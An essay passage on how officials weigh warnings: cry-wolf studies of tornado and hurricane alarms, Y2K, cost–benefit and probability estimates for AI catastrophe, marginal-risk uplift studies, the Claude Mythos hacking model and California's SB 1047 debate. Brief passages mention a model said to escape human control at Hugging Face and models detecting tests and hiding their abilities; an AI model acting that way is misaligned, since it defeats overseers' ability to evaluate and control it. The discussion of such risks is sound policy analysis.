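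Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings what they had done, surveying them within a month of each event. For every ten points higher a county's false alarm ratio was, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Trainor and colleagues thought this was the first direct evidence of such a link and urged caution in interpreting it.

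Lim and colleagues then failed to find the link in four surveys, conducted in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether residents had acted on a warning. Those who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. After a false alarm, people mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning. About 58% said false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they became more critical.

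Hurricane studies have mostly found that false alarms have little effect on trust in later warnings. In 1996 much of the South Carolina coast evacuated twice, for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) found that these false alarms had done little to deter residents from leaving. Residents were more concerned that official orders took no account of their own circumstances. Earlier hurricane research had also found that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again.

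### Why the findings differ

One reason is that people don't know how many false alarms they have had. In surveys by Lim and colleagues, residents estimated on average that 39% of warnings were false alarms. The actual figure for their counties was about 88%, and residents' estimates were uncorrelated with the actual rates. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. People who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms.

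That last result complicates the findings of *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), a large regional survey. People who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but distrust may also make people remember more errors. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, since the survey also found that perceptions partly reflected real experience. Similarly, a policymaker who distrusts AI safety experts for political reasons may recall failed predictions that a friendlier colleague has forgotten.

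The two tornado surveys also used different samples. About 30% of Lim and colleagues' respondents lived in counties where every recent tornado warning had been false, and the average county had only about 13 warnings in five years. False alarm rates based on so few warnings are noisy, and these were clustered near 100%, so the survey could easily have missed a real effect.

Trust also depends on whether people can see why an alarm was false. A family that evacuates for a hurricane that misses them can see it destroy houses in the next state. But when no tornado follows a tornado warning, the weather service has no regular way to tell the public that none came, or why. Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, and 35% described a warning issued without good cause. A few said forecasters had lied. Others described a reasonable warning about a storm that changed course, and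 people who see a false alarm that way have little reason to ignore the next warning.

The cry-wolf effect therefore seems to be real but moderate, and worst when alarms are frequent and unexplained. Sirens fit that description. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the weather service found that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. In Carnation, a town in Washington state with a faulty dam siren, a resident who still cared about the dam told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real, a delay that could kill her if the dam failed.

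### Near misses

Some false alarms are near misses, in which the danger was real but happened to do no harm. Barnes and colleagues (2007), in *False alarms and close calls*, argue that official statistics misrepresent forecasters' skill because they do not separate near misses from plain errors. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing note for people who run warning systems, says that the public can also confuse the two, and recommends explaining why each one happened.

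A near miss can make people more careful or less. In experiments by Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, people who learned that a home had come through earlier storms unharmed were less inclined to protect it against the next one. They were more inclined to protect it if the description included a sign of how easily somebody could have been hurt. Officials could take the breach of Hugging Face as reassurance that engineers can contain a runaway model, or as a warning that models can escape human control.

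### The Y2K problem

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power stations and air traffic control might fail at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax or a racket for consultants.

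A quiet New Year was weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that the fault would have caused serious disruption if left alone, and that the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing any disruption. A quiet New Year should then lower your estimate that the fault was serious from 50% to about 49%. Quiet in a place that made no repairs would be much stronger evidence. If a serious fault would have left such a place only a 10% chance of a quiet night, quiet there should lower your estimate from 50% to about 9%.

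Sceptics of the spending on Y2K repairs pointed to countries such as Italy, which had started late and spent little but had few problems. The economist John Quiggin made a similar argument about small businesses and schools in Australia, and concluded that much of the spending had been unnecessary. Defenders replied that the countries that did less depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs that software companies had made for customers everywhere.

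The best evidence that the Y2K bug was real came from tests before 2000, when engineers set clocks forward and saw programs fail. Some faults also remained after the repairs, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Most likely, the danger was real and the most important repairs were worth making, but many organisations paid in advance to fix faults that would have been cheap to repair once they appeared.

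Officials get little thanks for prevention even when it works. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, though they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Influenza experts faced a related problem when the 2009 pandemic turned out milder than many had feared. AI companies will face this problem too if their safeguards against biological misuse work.

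### How far this applies to AI

The cost–loss rule applies to AI as it does to frost, provided people can agree on rough figures for the costs. The finding that people forgive false alarms they understand probably applies too, since it does not depend on anything specific to weather. The size of the cry-wolf effect is less likely to carry over. A tornado warning names a place and expires within hours, so a resident can learn from a dozen of them in five years. Warnings of an AI catastrophe are few, and because they often have no date, listeners can decide for themselves when one has failed.

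Warnings about AI also come from many speakers. Suppose 30 experts each have a 5% chance, independently, of raising an unfounded alarm in any given year. Each will do it about once in 20 years, which is a respectable record, but there is a 79% chance that at least one of them will do it in a particular year. A policymaker who thinks of them all as "the AI doomers" may hold that false alarm against the experts who didn't raise it. The National Weather Service doesn't have this problem, because it is the only body that issues official tornado warnings in the United States.

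Older warnings about technology may be a closer comparison than storms. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 health scares from the 1950s and 1960s, over subjects such as DDT, fluoridation and birth control pills. He looked for features visible at the start that separated the true warnings from the false, including who first raised the alarm and what biases its main sponsors had. Mazur reasonably assumes that regulators lose credibility when they act on a warning that proves false, but he didn't measure this. He used cases a generation old because it can take that long to learn who was right. If AI warnings take as long, policymakers will have to judge today's experts well before they know which of them were right.

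None of these studies tested warnings about AI or the reactions of officials, and no well-known study has. The closest substitute for officials was students pretending to run a road maintenance company. Real officials may mind false alarms more than householders do, because they have to defend the money they spent on a danger that never arrived. But officials usually have weeks to question an expert, while a family under a tornado warning has minutes. In laboratory tasks, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was genuine.

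## What government analysts accept as evidence

An official with weeks to examine a warning will usually hand it to economists, intelligence analysts and lawyers. Each profession has rules about what a claim must contain before the government can act on it. Most of those rules developed in response to dangers whose harm people could count, such as car crashes and toxic chemicals, so a warning about advanced AI can fail to meet them even when the official trusts the expert who gave it.

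### The price of 340 million lives

American agencies must compare the benefits of a major regulation with its costs, following Circular A-4, guidance from the White House budget office. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023, and the Trump administration went back to the 2003 version in February 2025. Dudley (2025), who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, complains in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that the 2023 rewrite seemed designed to steer results towards the Biden administration's preferences.

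To express deaths in dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one expected death. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives that as the health department's current figure. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million.

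Suppose an analyst applies this method to human extinction, counting only the 340 million people in the United States and valuing each life at a slightly more cautious $13 million. The total is $4.42 quadrillion. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, the expected loss is $4.4 trillion, more than half of what the federal government spends in a year. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $4.4 billion. Using the health department's value for a life would raise both results by 8%, while switching between the two probabilities changes the result a thousandfold. Nobody can measure which probability is closer to the truth.

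Cost–benefit methods work when analysts can put a probability on a harm with reasonable confidence. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls the cases where they can't a major blind spot, and decision theorists have not agreed on how to handle them.

The 2003 circular offers a way round the problem, called break-even analysis. As with the cost–loss rule for storm warnings, the analyst calculates a threshold, but officials then judge whether the regulation would plausibly reach it. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for counterterrorism regulations. On the figures above, an AI testing programme that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it lowers that year's chance of extinction by one in 4.4 million.

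A change in risk of one in 4.4 million is so small that almost any measure could plausibly cause it, in either direction. An official could therefore use the same calculation to justify restricting open models, because terrorists might misuse them, or subsidising them, because safety researchers need them.

American agencies may never do this calculation. Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that President Trump's orders have in effect replaced the comparison of costs and benefits with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. Under that test, a rule would get no credit for preventing a catastrophe. But Trump's main deregulation order exempts rules that serve a national security function, so experts have a practical reason to describe AI as a security problem. Congress can also pass a law without any cost–benefit analysis.

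### Scales that stop too soon

Some of Britain's rules for government analysts reduce the weight of a warning about AI, whatever the probability of harm. In *The Green Book* (2026), HM Treasury tells analysts to count effects on UK residents, to look ten years ahead when they appraise a regulation, and to treat effects on national security as generally impossible to price. When a proposal's main benefit has no price, analysts can compare the costs of different ways to achieve it. This helps them find the cheapest AI testing regime, but they still need another way to decide whether to have one.

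Discounting further reduces the weight given to future harms. Under the British rate for health, a life lost in 50 years counts for about half as much as a life lost today. Under the 2003 American circular, it counts for 23% as much at the standard rate of 3%, and 3% as much at the standard rate of 7%.

The Treasury already includes a figure for catastrophe in every appraisal. Its standard discount rate is 3.5% a year, and HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) attributes one percentage point of that to catastrophic risk. The category is much broader than extinction and includes disruption from natural disasters. Officials assume the 1% rather than deriving it from data. Raising it would weaken the case for prevention, because future benefits would count for less.

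Britain's National Risk Register scores each danger from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. In the 2023 edition, the lowest likelihood score covers everything below 0.2%, so a chance of 0.1% and a chance of one in a million get the same score. The highest impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so an event that killed everyone in the country would score the same as a very bad flood. Analysts score a "reasonable worst case", which excludes the most unlikely versions of an event. The 2023 edition listed AI among long-term "chronic" risks and left it off the grid of likelihood and impact scores.

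American intelligence analysts use standard phrases for probability. The lowest, "remote" or "almost no chance", means 1–5%, so the scale has no term for 0.1%. Analysts separately state how confident they are in a judgement, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. Doing the same would help AI safety experts, many of whom would have to say "a 10% chance, with low confidence" to be honest. Instead, they often give a single percentage without indicating how little supports it.

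Lawyers ask whether an agency has the power to act and whether its reasons would survive in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on the carcinogen benzene because the agency had not shown that existing exposure posed a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death might well be significant and that one in a billion clearly was not. Dudley adds that courts increasingly expect agencies to show clear authority from Congress, which has not passed a general AI safety law.

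Agencies are also wary of large benefit figures because they fear being sued. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (February 2026) withdrew guidance that had valued a child's life at about twice an adult's. Its reasons included the risk of litigation and the appearance of "improperly inflating benefits". An analyst who multiplies a guessed probability by $4.42 quadrillion is likewise open to the charge of inflating benefits.

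### Where the probabilities come from

Early arguments about AI risk relied on thought experiments. The best known, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The story shows that a system could do enormous harm without malice, but it contains nothing an analyst could enter in a risk assessment.

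In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, then at Coefficient Giving, put the worry about power-seeking AI into a form closer to an official assessment. He divided it into six claims about the period to 2070, including that people will be able to build capable AI agents, that they will have strong reasons to, and that some of those agents will seek power in harmful ways. He gave each claim a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying these gives about a 5% chance that all six are true. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

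An analyst can at least see where to disagree with this estimate, but the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Lowering each of Carlsmith's figures by ten points would give 1.6%, while raising each by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, would give 13%. Few people could justify assigning 65% rather than 55% to a claim about 2070.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, the same as in the previous year's survey. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question's wording.

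Wording mattered far more elsewhere in the survey. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when the question asked about every occupation instead. An occupation is only a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more demanding exercise from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments for months and could earn money for persuading one another. At the end the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. In 2023 the institute brought together a smaller group, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical,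 for eight weeks of discussion. They too finished far apart. (Coefficient Giving has funded both the institute and Grace's surveys.)

| Who | Question | Median | Expected US loss at $13M a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | $884 trillion |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcome, no date | 5% | $221 trillion |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | $133 trillion |
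| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | $17 trillion |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | $5.3 trillion |

The last column is only a rough guide because it treats every bad outcome as the death of all Americans and ignores discounting. But even on the sceptics' figure, a rule that removed one hundredth of the danger would be worth $53 billion, far more than any testing programme is likely to cost. The disagreement over the size of the danger therefore matters less for cheap policies than one might expect. Analysts would still need to know how much of the danger a given rule would remove, which the surveys did not cover.

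Analysts have good reason to doubt even the sceptics' number. When the institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5%. When it showed others the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Forecasters' answers presumably vary less with how the question is asked, but those who did best on the tournament's short-term questions did not clearly favour high or low estimates of the long-term danger.

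AI safety experts sometimes say that sceptical researchers haven't read the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found some support for this in a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were less familiar with the idea were more likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risk.

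The correlation was weak, though, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, so the worry may come first. When Field gave participants a short passage on AI risk, their views hardly changed. 77% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many researchers who don't know the field's vocabulary still take its subject seriously.

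### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI destroying civilisation are too unreliable for policymakers to use. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past cases, but AI has never destroyed a civilisation, and nothing similar enough has happened to use instead. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third way is personal judgement, but a forecaster's good record on elections does not show skill at judging events that almost never happen.

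They also argued that restrictions on what people may do are legitimate only if the government can give reasons those people could accept, and that a number reasonable people can dismiss as a guess is not such a reason. They still wanted governments to address the danger, through policies that would be worth having even if it turned out to be negligible. They opposed restrictions on AI development that make sense only if the danger is large.

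Defenders of the numbers reply that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. A government that rejects a $1 billion testing programme is acting as if the programme would reduce the danger by less than the break-even amount. Scott Alexander, defending probabilities for one-off events earlier that year, argued that listeners also learn more from a number than from a word like "unlikely", which one person may take to mean 30% and another 3%.

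Governments also act on probabilities they can't measure when they have to. In 2011 American officials gave President Obama estimates from about 40% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. They had no comparable cases from which to calculate a probability, but Obama ordered the raid anyway. The Treasury's 1% for catastrophe is no better founded than many estimates of AI risk. But Obama's advisers had photographs and intercepted calls that others could re-examine, and they learned within days whether bin Laden was there.

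Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the published figures alone cannot support a cost–benefit analysis. An estimate that changes from 5% to one in 15 million depending on how the question is asked is not a measurement. That doesn't mean officials should treat the chance as zero. An expert who told a minister "I can't defend 10%, but I can't get it below 1% either, and here is what would change my mind" would be claiming less and be harder to dismiss.

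### The demand to show marginal risk

Some officials ask what AI lets people do that they could not do already, which researchers can test. The risk AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible is called marginal risk. For example, a chatbot adds little risk if it repeats instructions that a would-be poisoner could find in a library.

In a 2024 paper on models that anyone can download, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess marginal risk. Under their method, an analyst describes the threat, establishes how large it was before the models came out and how well existing defences worked, and only then looks for evidence that the models make it worse. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. That July the US Commerce Department used marginal risk as its test and concluded that it did not have enough evidence to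 restrict such models.

The evidence has since become stronger, though it remains mixed. Researchers measure marginal risk with uplift studies, in which some participants get an AI model and others only the internet. In January 2024, OpenAI reported that biology experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher for accuracy in planning a biological threat than experts without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a small trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a written plan as people without it. The nonprofit Active Site then tested 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. A model that helps people write a plan may therefore be much less help to novices doing the laboratory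 work.

One weakness of marginal risk as a standard is that the baseline rises with each new model. Suppose each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the tools already available, and the government steps in only if the increase reaches 50%. Five releases in a row would pass, and together they would multiply the chance by about 2.5. Analysts can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before 2023.

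### "Evidence-based" policy and its critics

Demands for better evidence are themselves disputed. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he objected to rules made without an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The following February, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned that regulators who must wait for proof of harm may wait forever, because AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems and choose what to publish. They compared such demands to the calls for more research that tobacco and oil companies used to delay regulation.

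Bommasani and 19 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued for evidence-based AI policy in *Science* that July. They accepted that people can misuse the phrase to excuse delay, so they proposed that governments produce the evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about safety, tracking harms after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

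The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also recommended rules that generate information, such as registering models and protecting whistleblowers. The groups differ mostly on what a government should do while it waits for evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Officials may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, but if they wait, the danger may arrive before they have any defence against it.

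Rules that produce information are the best answer anyone has offered to the dilemma, because they cost little and remain useful if the danger proves small. The information could also show that the sceptics are right. These rules would not be enough if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly, because a government might not learn of it until the first disaster.

The burden of proof may matter more than the quality of the evidence. One proposal is to make developers write a safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe enough to release. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case on hacking, with seven independent parts that must all be true. A reader who is 95% confident in each part can be only 70% confident in the whole fragment, and would need 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall.

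Carlsmith's argument has the same arithmetic problem. If the people who fear AI must prove every step, their six plausible claims combine to give only a 5% risk, whereas if companies must prove every step, seven well-supported claims still leave 30% doubt. An official can therefore reach either conclusion without new facts about AI, by deciding which side has the burden of proof.

### What Claude Mythos did that arguments had not

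By 2026 AI safety experts had more to offer than thought experiments and surveys. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It emphasises harder tests of hacking ability, uplift studies and shared reports of serious incidents, all of which an analyst can check.

Events that spring tested whether such evidence works better. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in 2025, he promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because it could find and exploit software flaws. Within about a month, the administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea it had scrapped when it revoked President Biden's order. Google,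 Microsoft and xAI agreed to give Lutnick's department early access to their models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, an opinion column whose author is engaged to an Anthropic employee, describes the new mood as a mild panic. A June executive order then called for a voluntary system of access to models up to 30 days before release.

The administration still did not trust Anthropic and was in court defending its decision to label the company a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models. At the same time, according to Platformer, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in Microsoft products. The agency's staff could check whether the flaws were real, so their opinion of Anthropic's motives or donors hardly mattered. The ministers' advisers who suspected hype when CeSIA's head raised Mythos presumably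 could not run the model themselves.

Mythos also posed a kind of threat that the government already handled. Agencies were responsible for protecting power grids and banks from hackers, and they had lawyers and budgets for it. Officials could see that a foreign intelligence service might soon have a similar tool without needing a probability of extinction. They could also see the marginal risk, because Mythos had found flaws that earlier tools and human experts had missed. By July, Bengio and colleagues reported that new models had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

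Epoch AI reviewed the evidence that was public in June and found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit flaws, but was unsure how much better it was at finding them in practice. Officials acted before anyone had settled that question, so the demonstration persuaded them without meeting the standard that critics had set for AI safety experts.

Other things changed at the same time. Platformer points to public anger over data centres, which was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. David Sacks had left his post as AI adviser for a seat on a science advisory council, so part of the shift may reflect the change in advisers. The government also wanted to use Mythos itself. Platformer reports that one set of officials was phasing out Anthropic's models while another was trying to spread Mythos through the government. An agency that asks for early access to a powerful hacking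 model may fear it, want to use it, or both.

The officials changed their minds about hacking but little else. Sacks kept calling Anthropic's proposals regulatory capture, and Trump dismissed an international slowdown that September. Someone who watches a model break into software learns that AI can be a weapon, but doesn't necessarily learn that people might lose control of it.

Nobody can safely demonstrate that second danger in a comparable way, and tests for its early signs are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can now sometimes detect when researchers are testing them and may hide what they can do. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well in such a test would behave the same way unobserved.

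## California's SB 1047: the charges tested on one bill

Two years before Claude Mythos, AI safety experts backed a California bill, SB 1047, to guard against dangers that nobody could yet demonstrate. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then opponents had made most of the familiar charges against its supporters, accusing them of taking effective altruist money, having a conflict of interest, relying on science fiction and seeking regulatory capture. The bill's author, the governor and the best-known members of Congress who opposed it were all Democrats, so the association of AI safety with one party explains little of the outcome.

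### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three outside groups sponsored it: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action. In California, a bill's sponsors help draft and promote it.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its computing threshold is ten times the one in Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, and training a model at that threshold would cost about $140 million at the same chip prices. Cheaper chips would eventually let smaller firms train models with 10²⁶ operations, but models that cost less than $100 million would still be exempt.

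Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. A critical harm was either mass casualties from weapons such as bioweapons, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from crimes an AI committed with little human oversight. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Employees could warn state officials about a dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law.

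The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. The bill applied a version of the marginal risk test by excluding harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Earlier versions were stricter. The California Legislature's April draft had no cost floor, and it covered models trained with less computing if they performed as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would in 2024. It required executives to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new agency, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener added the $100 million floor by the summer and made larger concessions in August, which Calvin lists in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written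 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Wiener removed the perjury clause and the new agency, limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent risk, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

### The experts on each side

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, supported the bill. They and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the "bare minimum", since it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years.

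Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image dataset helped start the deep learning boom, led the academic opposition. In a Fortune article that August, Li (2024) argued that the bill would hurt small developers, universities and open models. Andrew Ng objected that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology. VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun considered fears of existential danger premature and a threat to open research.

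A legislator could not settle this by counting famous names, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who disagreed about the bill, had shared the Turing Award for the same research. Many of the disagreements also concerned the bill's effects on start-ups and open models, which winning a Turing Award does not qualify someone to predict.

### The charges against the supporters

Gorrell (2024) made the fullest case against the sponsors that July in Pirate Wires, a publication founded by an executive at Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. Gorrell noted that the Center for AI Safety had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and claimed that its lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the group's lawyer, said the group gave technical advice and Wiener's staff made the decisions. Wiener had published an outline in September 2023, five months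 before the bill, so he had at least taken up the idea early.

The stronger charge concerned Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director. He had co-founded Gray Swan, which makes tools for testing the safety of AI models and launched publicly on 16 July. Two weeks earlier, while the company was still operating in secret, he had testified for a bill that would make AI developers test their models and hire auditors. He replied that Gray Swan had no plans to offer such audits. The article pointed out that developers might still buy its testing tools to comply with the bill.

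On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, put the stake's value at about $20 million on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Few people would give up that much for a bill they didn't believe in, so the divestment is good evidence of his sincerity. But he gave up the shares only after critics had found them. If he had given them up before testifying, or at least declared them, his opponents would have had a much weaker case.

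Li had a similar problem, since she had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned hardest against the bill, as Lovely points out in *With Newsom’s veto, Big Tech beats democracy*. Neither her article in Fortune nor the members of Congress who relied on it mentioned this. The undisclosed interest seems to have done Li little harm. Lovely, who favoured the bill, describes her as wrong on the facts, but her start-up doesn't prove that, just as Gray Swan doesn't prove that Hendrycks was wrong.

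Some investors dismissed the danger as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues answered that if it were, companies should not mind being held accountable for preventing it. That argument works for liability, because a company never pays for a catastrophe that does not happen, but not for audits and safety protocols, which cost the same whether or not the danger is real.

### Prison, kill switches and start-ups

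Opponents' most alarming claim, that developers might face jail just for "failing to anticipate misuse of their software", was false under every version of the bill. It appeared in a letter organised by Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and signed by more than 130 founders. The April draft made lying in a certificate perjury, which requires a knowingly false statement. It also protected developers who honestly but wrongly concluded that their model was exempt, provided that they reported the mistake and stopped using the model until they complied with the rules. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim a scare tactic.

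Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) defended a milder version. It accepted that perjury must be deliberate, but argued that executives would have to swear to vague estimates, such as the "magnitude" of harms a model might cause, without being sure which omissions a prosecutor would treat as lies. It argued that lawyers would then tell them to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates useless. This was a fair criticism of the drafting. Wiener removed the perjury clause two weeks later.

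The argument over "kill switches" was closer. Opponents feared that a company would have to be able to switch off copies of an open model that strangers had downloaded, which would make releasing one impossible. Wiener said that the duty applied only to copies in the developer's possession, and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz replied that the amended definition set this limit for modified versions of a model but not for the model itself. The final text set it for both. Opponents were probably wrong about what the bill meant, but they had found a gap in its wording.

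Supporters also simplified the bill when Wiener, Bengio and others said that it applied only to models costing more than $100 million. Under the final text, anyone who adapted such a model using more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also became a developer with their own duties, though few start-ups would do that. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many of its start-ups had raised more than $100 million, but a company can raise that much without spending it all on computing for one model.

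### What the companies did

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | National security belongs to the federal government; companies might leave |
| Meta | Opposed | It would deter innovation and the release of open models |
| Google | Opposed | California would become one of the worst places to develop AI |
| Anthropic | Would not support it in July; mildly favourable in August | Real dangers, but rules too rigid for a young field |
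| xAI | Elon Musk, its founder, backed it | "Risk to the public" |

OpenAI, Meta and Google could all have afforded to comply with the bill, and all three tried to stop it. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the charge that large companies wanted strict safety rules to shut out rivals. OpenAI (2024) said that it supported some of the bill's aims but wanted Congress to act instead. That preference was consistent with its chief executive's request to Congress a year earlier for a licensing agency, but it was also convenient for the company because Congress was not close to passing anything.

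In July, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to drop the new agency, stop regulating the content of safety plans, narrow the whistleblower rules and allow 15 days to report an incident. In return, it proposed that a company share liability for a catastrophe if shortcomings in its safety plan had contributed. Anthropic argued that this should appeal to "honest skeptics", who could ignore the danger at their own risk. Lawmakers could support the liability proposal without believing anyone's forecast. The other requests would have reduced the bill's demands on Anthropic, and they look more like regulatory capture through weak rules than through strict ones.

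Wiener accepted many of the changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it said had paid too little attention, until very late, to burdens that did nothing to prevent catastrophes. An earlier draft, for example, regulated how cloud providers and AI developers set their prices. Whatever they thought of Hinton, legislators who disliked such rules had a reason to distrust the whole bill.

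Musk called his support a "tough call", according to Fortune (2024). He had warned about AI for a decade, and xAI would have had to obey the same rules. But Hendrycks also advised xAI on safety, and xAI was well behind OpenAI, so a determined critic could find a motive for Musk as well.

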